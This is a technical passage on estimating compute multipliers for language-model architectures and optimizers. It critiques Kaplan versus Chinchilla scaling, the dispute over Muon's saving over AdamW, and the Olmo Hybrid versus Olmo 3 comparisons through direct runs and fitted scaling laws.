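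Merrill and colleagues used this method in their smaller experiments, with budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. At each budget they lowered the learning rate to zero over 5% of the tokens, measured the loss, and then reset the learning rate and continued. Five separate runs would have processed almost twice as many tokens.

### How the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws came to disagree

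Mistakes in several of these steps led to the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88. In the 2022 Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5. With ten times the compute, a developer following the first law would make the model 7.6 times as large and train it on only 1.3 times as many tokens. A developer following the second would increase both about 3.2-fold.

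Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation by reproducing the older result and then correcting its method in stages. They used models with 5 to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

| Stage | Exponent for the best model size |
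|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in the compute | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Cosine decay matched to each budget | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Omitting the output layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models reached their compute-optimal number of tokens around or before the end of that period, so they needed extra tokens to complete the warmup. Every model also used a batch size of about 524,000 tokens, which left the smallest runs with only a few hundred updates.

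Matching the learning-rate decay to each budget explained little of the disagreement, contrary to what Hoffmann and colleagues suspected. It did lower the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets. An unfinished schedule can therefore distort a multiplier even if it hardly affects the best split between parameters and tokens.

The other mistakes mainly affected small models. Fixing the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. If the baseline alone had these mistakes, a new architecture would seem to have a large advantage that shrank with scale, even if the two were equally good.

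Some errors in counting parameters matter less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that Hoffmann and colleagues' main results barely change whichever of several parameter counts is used for their models. The results were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors. For example, adding or omitting a fixed number of parameters changes a small model's count proportionally more than a large one's.

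### The dispute over Muon

Muon is an optimizer whose estimated multiplier over AdamW has ranged from about 1.1 to 2. AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole matrix of parameters at once so that it has about the same strength in every direction, instead of being dominated by a few. AdamW still handles the parameters Muon isn't suited to, such as the embeddings.

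The twofold claim comes from *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Moonshot AI. They first found that Muon's advantage faded as they trained larger models on more text. They added weight decay and rescaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's. They then trained five model sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with about 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. In their fitted scaling laws, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a multiplier of 1.9.

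This comparison seems to favour AdamW, because Liu and colleagues searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon without a separate search. Wen and Hall nevertheless measured much smaller gains from Muon, at most 1.4 times AdamW's speed and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They predict from their fitted curves that a 7-billion-parameter model would have a slightly higher loss if trained with Muon than with AdamW.

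Model size can't explain the disagreement, because the two ranges overlap. The learning rates may be part of the answer. Liu and colleagues used about 0.0009 for their model with 545 million parameters, while Wen and Hall's searches at 520 million generally settled on 0.004 to 0.008. The models and data differ, so this doesn't prove that Liu and colleagues' baseline was weak. But the fault in the GPT-3 recipe was a learning rate that was too low.

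Liu and colleagues' curves also show a slowly shrinking advantage. AdamW's loss falls slightly faster with compute (an exponent of 0.054 against 0.052), so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the multiplier by roughly 8%. The exact rate is uncertain because the published exponents are rounded.

Their larger test is less informative about the final models. They trained two mixture-of-experts models with about 15 billion parameters each, one with each optimizer, and compared them after 1.2 trillion tokens of a 5.7-trillion-token schedule. The Muon model did better on 10 of 11 benchmarks. But the learning rate was still about 89% of its peak at that point, and Wen and Hall cite this comparison as an example of what to avoid.

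Carefully tuned comparisons can also disagree. A benchmark that Semenov and colleagues published at about the same time ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Its most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and Hall's own runs used at least 400,000, and they attribute the disagreement mostly to this difference. More recent results in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) fit this explanation. On two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 72 billion total parameters, Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. A developer who trains on thousands of chips and needs large batches may therefore gain more from Muon than a small laboratory would.

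In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a multiplier of only about 1.1 for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. To improve it, they looked at weight decay, which indirectly controls the size of the weight matrices and therefore how far each update turns them. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the overall size of each matrix and of each update. With Hyperball, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, measured in tokens, and the advantage grew in longer runs. Hyperball starts slightly behind and overtakes only as the learning rate falls, so an early comparison would have given the wrong ranking. In an 8-billion-parameter test, Muon with Hyperball finished 0.04 nats below AdamW, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

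Hyperball may also make fair comparisons easier. When Wen and colleagues varied the depth and width of their models, the best learning rate for Hyperball changed by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for AdamW and ordinary Muon. This makes it safer to reuse settings tuned on a small model for a larger one.

Tuning both versions can remove most of an apparent gain. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) examined a variation on Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the variation had a compute multiplier of 1.52 over ordinary Muon. After a joint search over learning rate and weight decay for each version, the multiplier was 1.03.

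These models had only 1.9 million active parameters. At 15 million, the advantage after tuning was somewhat larger, 0.0051 bits per byte instead of 0.0036, but that result relies on one run per setting and on best values outside the tested range. Xin also tried to predict the best settings at 15 million from two smaller sizes. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, and using them raised the loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, a sizeable part of the advantage being measured. Changing the schedule also changed the best settings. For the product of learning rate and weight decay, the variation's best value was 1.4 times ordinary Muon's under a cosine schedule and 0.29 times under warmup-stable-decay.

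For ordinary Muon on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, the evidence supports a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4 better than it supports 2. There is less evidence for much larger models. According to the PyTorch project, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 were trained with Muon or a variant of it. Their developers evidently thought it worth using at that scale, but their choice doesn't show how much compute it saved.

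### Tuning an old baseline

Old architectures need even more care, because few people still know how to train them well at a modern scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was standard in language modelling before the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so the result depends heavily on whether the LSTM was trained as well as it could have been.

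The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer, and LSTMs with one and two layers. At each of 11 network widths, they tried eight learning rates, each about 1.8 times the one before. They fitted a parabola to the resulting losses and took its lowest point as the best learning rate. They then fitted the best rate as a function of model size and used that fit to set the learning rates for the main experiments. To save compute, they ran each trial on only 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens, so the search may have missed a shift in the best rate over longer runs.

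Most of the other LSTM settings came from a strong recipe published in 2017, but Gundlach and colleagues left out its dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. Dropout helps when a model sees a small dataset many times, but it is unnecessary with plenty of fresh web text. With the learning rate tuned in both cases, a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it. With their loss floor of 1.9 and the LSTM's fitted exponent of 0.067, that difference corresponds to roughly eight times the compute. Keeping dropout could have inflated the transformer's multiplier by about that much at this model size.

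They also compared one layer with two. The one-layer version worked better at every size they tested, and its loss fell faster with compute, so they used it as the baseline.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters could still narrow the gap or even change how the LSTM scales. They found very little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. They also point to SGD, an older and simpler optimizer than Adam. Researchers long considered SGD much worse for training transformers, until they found better settings that left only a small difference.

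During training, the LSTM's error signal travelled back through only 32 tokens, although both architectures read text in stretches of 128. A longer span might lower the LSTM's loss and so reduce the transformer's multiplier. Limiting the text to 128 tokens, however, probably lowers the multiplier, because a transformer's direct access to earlier tokens is more useful in longer passages.

### A checklist for published claims

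| Question | Warning sign | Likely effect on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Did both models use the same data, tokenizer and context length? | Losses per token from different tokenizers, or newer data on one side | Either direction; too high if the new model had better data or more context |
| Did each side have its own search for settings, with similar effort? | Shared settings, or a search for the new method only | Usually too high |
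| Do the best settings lie inside the tested range? | A best value at the edge | Too high if it is the baseline's, too low if it is the new method's |
| Is the baseline as good as published models of the same size, data and budget? | A clearly higher loss, or a recipe that is several years old | Too high |
| Do the parameter counts and training speeds match? | A larger or slower new model, with results only in tokens | Too high |
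| Did every run finish its learning-rate decay? | Losses taken from the middle of a run | Too high if the baseline is unfinished, too low if the new model is |
| Did the researchers retune or check the settings at each model size? | Settings copied from the smallest models | A false trend with scale |
| Do the batch size and tokens per parameter resemble those of the intended use? | One small batch size, or compute-optimal runs only | May not carry over |

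## Reading the saving from two full training runs

The simplest way to measure a multiplier is to train each architecture once and compare the two loss curves. Researchers take the baseline's final loss as the target, find the point where the new model first reaches it, and divide the amount of training the baseline used by the amount the new model had used at that point. If the baseline finishes at a loss of 3.00 after 1 billion tokens and the new model reaches that loss after 650 million, the saving is 35% and the multiplier is 1.54.

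This direct method doesn't need a scaling law or extrapolation, because a better model reaches the baseline's final loss before the end of its own training run. If the new model never reaches that loss, researchers can instead find where the baseline reaches the new model's final loss. The multiplier is then below 1.

### Finding the crossing point

The loss recorded during training fluctuates because every batch contains different text. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Ask Self, Ask Others*, smooth it by averaging over the most recent 1% of the training budget. They then find the first point where the smoothed loss crosses the target, interpolating between the logged points on either side. If a model's smoothed loss is 3.02 at 600 million tokens and 2.98 at 700 million, a straight line between the two points crosses 3.00 at 650 million.

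Noise left after smoothing tends to make the measured saving too large, because the earliest crossing may come from a brief dip in the loss. A wider smoothing window removes more noise but also averages in older, higher losses.

The choice of target loss matters because the gap between the curves can change during training. A researcher who picks the target after seeing the curves could choose the one that gives the largest saving. Using the baseline's final loss prevents this. It also tends to understate the saving, because the baseline has finished its learning-rate decay and the new model hasn't when it reaches that loss.

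Researchers can measure loss on training batches or held-out text to see when a run reaches the target. Measuring training loss takes no extra computation, but held-out loss is more reliable because every measurement uses the same text.

### How much the result varies between runs

Ge and colleagues' experiments show how noisy the direct method can be. They tested a variant of attention called Relation, which scores a token's link to itself differently from its links to earlier tokens. They trained models with about 10, 30 and 100 million parameters on 150 million, 450 million and 1.07 billion tokens. At each size they compared Relation with ordinary attention three times, each time with a different random seed, which determines choices such as the parameters' starting values.

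| Parameters | Seed | Target (training loss) | Token saving | Multiplier | Change in final held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 42 | 1.645 | 4.25% | 1.04 | −0.057 |
| 10 million | 43 | 1.696 | 10.88% | 1.12 | −0.042 |
| 10 million | 44 | 1.681 | 6.74% | 1.07 | −0.024 |
| 30 million | 42 | 1.302 | 6.74% | 1.07 | +0.005 |
| 30 million | 43 | 1.256 | 0.35% | 1.00 | −0.027 |
| 30 million | 44 | 1.304 | 9.89% | 1.11 | −0.024 |
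| 100 million | 42 | 2.915 | 6.48% | 1.07 | −0.033 |
| 100 million | 43 | 2.904 | 6.35% | 1.07 | −0.040 |
| 100 million | 44 | 2.871 | 0.60% | 1.01 | −0.020 |

The savings range from 0.35% to 10.88% and don't match the held-out losses well. With 30 million parameters and seed 42, Relation apparently saved 6.74% of the tokens but finished with a slightly worse held-out loss. With seed 43, it saved almost nothing but had its largest improvement in held-out loss at that size.

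Much of this variation probably comes from the target. For the smallest models, 1% of the budget is only about 11 updates, so the target depends on how easy those last batches were. The three targets at that size differ by 0.051 nats, while the same baselines' held-out losses differ by only 0.008. At every size, the seed with the lowest target also has the smallest saving, as we would expect if the baseline happened to finish on easy text and Relation had to match that loss earlier, on harder text.

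The average savings are 7.3%, 5.7% and 4.5% from the smallest models to the largest. Three runs per size are far too few to show that the saving declines with scale. If all nine pairs measure the same quantity, the average saving is 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Relation therefore probably saves some tokens. It doesn't seem to save time, because its fastest version processes only 90% to 93% as many tokens per second as standard attention code. Together with the average savings, this slower speed gives a time multiplier of about 0.97 at all three sizes.

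### The architecture of Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues apply the direct method at a much larger scale by comparing Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes their training data and code as well as the finished models.

Olmo 3 uses attention in every layer. For every token, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The head scores the current token's query against the keys of earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. It can therefore retrieve a particular earlier token precisely, but it has to store the keys and values of every token it can attend to. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and three out of four layers use a window of only 4,096 tokens to save computation.

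Merrill and colleagues replaced those windowed layers with recurrent ones called Gated DeltaNet layers. In each head the fixed-size memory is a matrix S of 192 by 96 numbers, and at token t it changes as follows:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, I is the identity matrix, and y is the head's output. The memory is similar to a table in which values are filed under keys. An update has three parts:

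- α, a number between 0 and 1, fades everything in the memory.
- The expression in brackets multiplies whatever the memory holds under the current key by 1 − 2β. If β is near 0, the old entry stays. If β is one half, the layer erases it, and if β is near 1, its sign flips.
- The last term files the new value under the key.

The query then reads from the updated memory. Except for I and the old memory, all these numbers depend on the current token, so the model learns what to keep and what to overwrite.

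With a suitable key, flipping signs swaps two entries in the memory. This helps with state tracking, which means following something that changes step by step, such as the position of a ball under shuffled cups. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot do this reliably at every sequence length. The weakness of recurrent layers is that their fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of the two can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In one such problem, the model has to follow a series of swaps between pointers and then look up the item that one pointer ends at.

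It is less clear that state tracking explains the lower loss on ordinary text. When Merrill and colleagues tested models with 1 billion parameters, a hybrid without the sign flip reached 0.667 bits per byte on a set of benchmark tasks, about the same as the 0.669 reached by a hybrid with it.

### What the two 7-billion-parameter runs showed

Olmo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched its web-text loss after about 3.9 trillion tokens, a saving of 35%, and its MMLU score after about 3.0 trillion, a saving of 49%. On six other benchmarks, the savings ranged from 19% to 58%, or multipliers of 1.23 to 2.38.

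The loss-based figure of 1.54 is sensitive to small errors in the loss. The hybrid's loss fell by only about 0.03 nats in the 2.1 trillion tokens after it matched Olmo 3. If it fell in a straight line, a hybrid loss 0.01 nats higher would reduce the saving to about 23% and the multiplier to 1.3, while a loss 0.01 nats lower would raise them to about 47% and 1.9. Any difference between the runs other than architecture could change the result this much if it shifted the loss by 0.01 nats.

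| Difference | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Its own mix | The improved mix from Olmo 3 32B | Probably favours the hybrid, by an unknown amount |
| Learning rate | Cosine decay planned for 5 trillion tokens, with the second half stretched to 5.93 trillion | Ordinary cosine decay | Unclear, probably small |
| Size | 32 heads, 6.8 billion parameters | 30 heads, 7.0 billion parameters | Slightly favours the hybrid |
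| Hardware | H100 GPUs | H100s, then newer B200s from about halfway | None on token counts, but total training times aren't comparable |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, then merged, with lightly filtered data and twice the batch size | Affects only the later benchmark scores |
| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Favours the hybrid on long texts |

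The data mix is the most important difference for the pre-training result. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) calls the comparison controlled and attributes the efficiency gain to the architecture, but also confirms that the data mix changed. Merrill and colleagues' early runs on the older mix don't show how much the new mix affected the final loss.

The effect of the difference in size is easier to estimate. The extra parameters account for a multiplier of about 1.06, and dividing that out leaves about 1.45 for everything else. The main evidence that the architecture accounts for most of the remainder is Merrill and colleagues' smaller experiments, in which both designs were trained on the same data and the hybrid also did better.

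### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

A multiplier based on loss is most useful if two models with the same loss are about equally capable. Research on this has been mixed. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models could be better than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. On three artificial datasets, simple classifiers that used the larger models' internal representations did 2.0% to 6.9% better.

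*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found, more reassuringly, that models with similar losses on the same pre-training data also have similar losses on many other tests, even if their architectures are very different. But changing the pre-training data does change the relationship between the losses. The different data mixes are therefore a bigger problem for the Olmo benchmark results, since the new mix could raise some scores and lower others even at the same loss.

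At the end of pre-training, the hybrid had a lower loss than Olmo 3 but did worse on code and general question answering. After mid-training, a shorter stage with more mathematics, code and question-answering data, it was ahead in every group:

| Group of tests | Olmo 3, before mid-training | Hybrid, before | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
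| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

Researchers who used code scores at the end of pre-training as the target would have concluded that the hybrid saved no training. Its later recovery on code suggests that the architecture wasn't a lasting obstacle to writing code, but the mid-training recipes also differed. The hybrid's final lead on code is only 0.8 points, and *Olmo 3* cautions that noise makes small differences between benchmark scores hard to trust. The hybrid was 0.1 points behind after mid-training on two benchmarks, one for code and one for mathematics, that Ai2 hadn't used while developing Olmo 3.

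The hybrid's advantage is larger on long texts. On RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, it scored 92.8 at 4,000 tokens, below Olmo 3's 95.8. At 64,000 tokens it scored 76.9, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, with both models adapted to longer texts by the same method. With a newer method, which removes the explicit encoding of token positions, the hybrid reached 85.0. But the hybrid had twice as much long-context training as Olmo 3, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. Pre-training loss would not have shown this advantage, because neither model was trained on more than 8,192 tokens at once during that stage.

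Further training produced more mixed results. After the stage that teaches the models to reason at length, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU to Olmo 3's 74.9, but was 2 to 3 points behind on competition mathematics. After a later stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, it scored 10.1 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and Olmo 3 scored 23.5. Nathan Lambert, who led this work, suggests in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the hybrid may need different training examples, since most of the early data came from other models and the recipe had been developed for Olmo 3. If so, the hybrid's lower mathematics scores are partly due to unequal tuning.

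The multiplier also leaves out the compute used in these later stages. Lambert reported that reinforcement learning initially took more compute for the hybrid than for Olmo 3, because the settings needed for accurate results slowed text generation. Merrill and colleagues say that later software improvements recovered much of the lost speed.

### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

A loss averaged over all tokens can hide large differences between models. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave the final versions of Olmo 3 and the hybrid identical text and compared their losses on each token. The hybrid's overall advantage was 0.032 nats, but it varied by type of token:

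- On content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, the advantage was 0.038 nats. On function words, such as "the" and "of", it was 0.024.
- On tokens that completed a five-token sequence already present in the text, it was only 0.0025.
- It was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in all seven kinds of text, though in one of them the difference could be due to chance.

The multiplier therefore depends partly on the evaluation text. The saving would probably be smaller on text with a lot of word-for-word repetition than on text with little.

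These patterns fit the strengths of the two kinds of layer. Attention can look up an earlier phrase or an open bracket directly, so a recurrent memory adds little in those cases. The memory may help more in predicting a noun or verb that depends on what has happened in the text so far. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role or attribute, while Olmo 3 was better at predicting closing brackets at every distance from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

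Li and Merrill found the same three patterns in two NVIDIA models, a transformer and a hybrid with about 8 billion parameters each. NVIDIA reported using the same training data for both, so the patterns are unlikely to come only from Ai2's change of data mix. But the NVIDIA models also differ in other parts of their architecture, so the comparison doesn't prove that the recurrent layers are responsible.

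The clearest evidence that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability comes from smaller, 1-billion-parameter models. A transformer and a purely recurrent model had about the same average loss late in training, so the direct method would give a multiplier close to 1. Yet the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on repeated five-token sequences, and its better predictions of new content words offset this. This is compatible with *LLMs on the Line*, because differences between types of token can cancel out in an average. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) concludes that overall loss is too blunt for comparing transformers with hybrids. Li and Merrill recommend also reporting the loss on repeated sequences and on new content words, which takes almost no extra work because researchers already compute the loss for every token.

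### What one pair of runs can establish

One pair of runs can show that one complete training recipe reached a given loss with fewer tokens than another. The Olmo result is fairly strong evidence that the hybrid's recipe did so, because the gap in loss is large for models of this size and the hybrid also did better on most benchmarks.

The exact saving is much less certain. Li and Merrill's 95% confidence interval for the overall gap is 0.029 to 0.035 nats, but this reflects only the choice of evaluation text, not how much the gap would change if Ai2 trained both models again. In Ge and colleagues' three comparisons at 100 million parameters, the gap in held-out loss had a standard deviation of about 0.01 nats. Variation of that size in the Olmo runs could move the saving from 35% to 23% or 47%. Models trained on trillions of tokens probably vary less, but one run of each isn't enough to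 confirm that. Researchers who can't repeat a large run can at least repeat smaller ones to estimate the noise.

A single pair of runs also can't show whether the saving would be larger or smaller for a model with 70 billion parameters. That requires runs at several sizes.

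## Fitting scaling laws and solving for the budget

Researchers can use small training runs to compare two architectures at sizes that nobody has trained. They train both architectures at several sizes and token budgets, fit a scaling law to each, and calculate how much training each would need to reach a chosen loss. This calculation magnifies small errors in the fitted constants. Far outside the range of the small runs, the ratio between the two training estimates may reflect those errors more than the architectures.

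### From a ladder to a multiplier

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train both architectures on the same data at a range of sizes and token budgets, and let the learning rate finish its decay before measuring each loss.
2. Fit L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to each architecture's losses separately.
3. Choose a target loss L* and, for a comparison in tokens, a model size N.
4. Solve each formula for the budget.
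5. Divide the baseline's budget by the new architecture's.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on resampled data to see how much the ratio varies.

For a budget in tokens, step 4 is

D = (B / (L* − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

Subtracting the irreducible loss and the penalty for limited size from the target loss leaves L* − E − A/N^α, the largest data penalty the model can have and still reach the target. If this value is zero or negative, a model of that size can't reach the target, however much text it trains on.

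When the budget is measured in compute, researchers calculate the lowest loss achievable with each budget and find the budget where that loss equals the target. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied this method to two existing laws without training any models. It took the lowest loss achievable with each budget under Kaplan and colleagues' law and calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Following the newer law was equivalent to having 1.75 times as much compute for models on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for models on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

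Some ladders fix a set of model sizes and train each on several amounts of text. *ArchSpace* (2026), a protocol for testing new architectures, instead fixes five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. In the setting that needs the least compute, the new architecture reuses the baseline's best model size, token count, learning rate and batch size. This avoids many training runs but can put the new architecture at a disadvantage.

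### The Olmo Hybrid ladder

Merrill and colleagues trained a ladder of models for each of three architectures: the two behind Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, and a third with only recurrent layers. The seven sizes were 60 million, 100 million, 190 million, 370 million, 600 million, 760 million and 1 billion parameters. Training each size at the five token budgets described earlier, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, gave 35 data points per architecture.

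This comparison is better controlled than the one between the full 7-billion-parameter models because every run used the same data mix and optimizer settings. The models at each size had the same width and number of layers, which gave the hybrids somewhat more parameters. The fit uses each model's exact parameter count. The loss is an average over 11 held-out collections, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers.

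Merrill and colleagues fit the law by minimizing the Huber loss of the errors in log L. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one unstable run can't dominate the fit. The fitted laws explain at least 99.8% of the variation in loss, and no prediction is off by more than about 1%. But loss falls so far across the ladder that almost any smooth curve would explain most of the variation, and a 1% error in loss can mean a large error in tokens.

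### Solving for tokens at 7 billion parameters

Merrill and colleagues set the target loss at 2.474 nats, the lowest that any model in the ladder reached. With their published constants, the calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model is:

| | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| A and α | 108.83 and 0.252 | 71.14 and 0.226 |
| B and β | 83.45 and 0.213 | 81.72 and 0.219 |
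| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.360 | 0.424 |
| Largest possible data penalty | 0.464 | 0.450 |
| Tokens needed | 38 billion | 21 billion |

With the exponents rounded to three decimals, the transformer needs 1.86 times as many training tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss. Merrill and colleagues used unrounded constants and got 35.1 billion tokens for the transformer and 20.9 billion for the hybrid, a multiplier of 1.68. Rounding the exponents to two decimals gives about 65 billion and 13 billion, a multiplier of 5. Checking a published multiplier therefore requires very precise constants.

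The table shows that the hybrid needs fewer tokens almost entirely because its β is 0.219 rather than 0.213, since dividing B by the largest possible data penalty gives about 180 for both architectures. However, Merrill and colleagues consider the two architectures' exponents statistically indistinguishable.

### How uncertain the ratio is

Merrill and colleagues used a bootstrap to get a rough estimate of the uncertainty. They resampled each architecture's data points at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the law 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For the 7-billion-parameter case, it runs from 0.91 to 3.47, so the data are compatible with a hybrid that needs anywhere from 10% more tokens than the transformer to less than a third as many.

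| Parameters | Transformer's tokens | Hybrid's tokens | Multiplier | 95% interval | Transformer's tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 billion | 587.1 billion | 1.32 | 0.67 to 4.02 | 777 |
| 3 billion | 90.0 billion | 57.2 billion | 1.57 | 1.11 to 2.50 | 30 |
| 7 billion | 35.1 billion | 20.9 billion | 1.68 | 0.91 to 3.47 | 5 |
| 13 billion | 21.5 billion | 12.3 billion | 1.75 | 0.84 to 4.12 | 1.7 |
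| 30 billion | 13.1 billion | 7.2 billion | 1.82 | 0.77 to 4.98 | 0.4 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.89 | 0.71 to 5.81 | 0.1 |

Five of the six intervals include 1. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter row, the only row where both token counts are within the ladder's range of 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

The other rows are far from normal practice because the target loss stays the same while the model grows. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches the target of 2.474 after only 9 billion tokens, or about one token for every eight parameters, whereas compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Nobody would train such a large model on so few tokens, so its multiplier of 1.89 has little practical meaning. The intervals are much too wide to show that the token saving grows steadily with model size, although Merrill and colleagues describe it that way.

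The evidence for the hybrid is stronger at the budgets the ladder covers, which go up to roughly 10²¹ FLOP. With a compute-optimal split of 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted laws predict a loss of 2.71 for the hybrid and 2.78 for the transformer, and the interval for the difference is 0.04 to 0.10 nats in the hybrid's favour. If the transformer's curve is treated as exact, this difference corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.7, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.2. At 10²² FLOP, beyond the ladder's largest runs, the difference could range from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's.

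These intervals are probably still too narrow. The five losses at each size come from a single run, so they share starting values and data order, and the 35 losses for each architecture come from only seven independent runs. Resampling whole runs would account for this. A bootstrap also can't detect whether the formula itself is wrong. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares six formulas fitted to the same losses, including the one Merrill and colleagues use, and treats the fitted constants as valid only for a single training recipe. Repeating the calculation with a second plausible formula would show how much the multiplier depends on the choice of formula.

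### Free and fixed exponents

When all five constants are free, very different combinations fit the data almost equally well. For example, a higher floor with steeper exponents can give nearly the same curve as a lower floor with shallower ones. The transformer's data coefficient B could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 495, and its floor E anywhere from 1.11 to 1.87.

Merrill and colleagues ran a second fit to narrow these ranges. They set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture, about the average from the free fits, and estimated only E, A and B. This gave a data coefficient of 94.9 for the transformer (interval 88.7 to 102.0) and 83.7 for the hybrid (80.2 to 87.1). The intervals don't overlap, and they call the hybrid's lower coefficient their most robust finding. Part of this precision comes from assuming that the exponents are equal, which the data don't establish.

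The coefficients differ by 13%, but that isn't the difference in tokens. Merrill and colleagues write that reducing a coefficient by a factor of k, with the floor fixed, lets a model reach the same loss with k-fold fewer resources. That would be true only if the exponent were 1. In the formula for D, the coefficient is raised to the power 1/β, so the token multiplier is

(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.77

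By the same rule, halving the coefficient would reduce the tokens needed about 23-fold. The same paper's theoretical appendix is correct on this point for parameters, where it makes the coefficient proportional to N^α, with N the number of parameters needed to learn a task.

The figure of 1.77 also assumes that the two architectures differ only in B. In the fixed-exponent fit, however, the hybrid has a slightly higher floor, 1.58 against the transformer's 1.55. Including every constant reduces the multiplier at 7 billion parameters to 1.46. The higher floor matters more as the models approach it:

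| Fit | Multiplier at a loss of 2.474 | Multiplier at Olmo 3's budget of 5.93 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free exponents | 1.68 | about 1.6 |
| Fixed exponents, difference in B only | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Fixed exponents, all constants | 1.46 | about 1.0 |

Rounding in the published constants could easily change the two approximate figures by a fifth. Even so, the complete fixed-exponent fit implies almost no saving at the scale of the real models, where the direct comparison gave 1.54. The free fit comes much closer to that figure, despite its wide intervals.

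The hybrid's higher floor may be an error caused by forcing the exponents to match. Merrill and colleagues use their theory to argue that the two architectures should have equal exponents, but the same theory predicts that the floor of the more expressive architecture, here the hybrid, should be no higher than the other's. The intervals for the two floors overlap, so the fit doesn't refute the theory. But the fixed-exponent fit is weaker evidence for any particular saving at larger scales than for the claim that the hybrid learns more from each token at the ladder's scale.

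### What an error in loss costs in tokens

Merrill and colleagues tested their fitted laws against three full-size models. The predicted loss was off by 0.28% for both Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, and by 1.69% for Olmo 3 32B. They conclude that the laws are reliable enough to project performance at larger scales.

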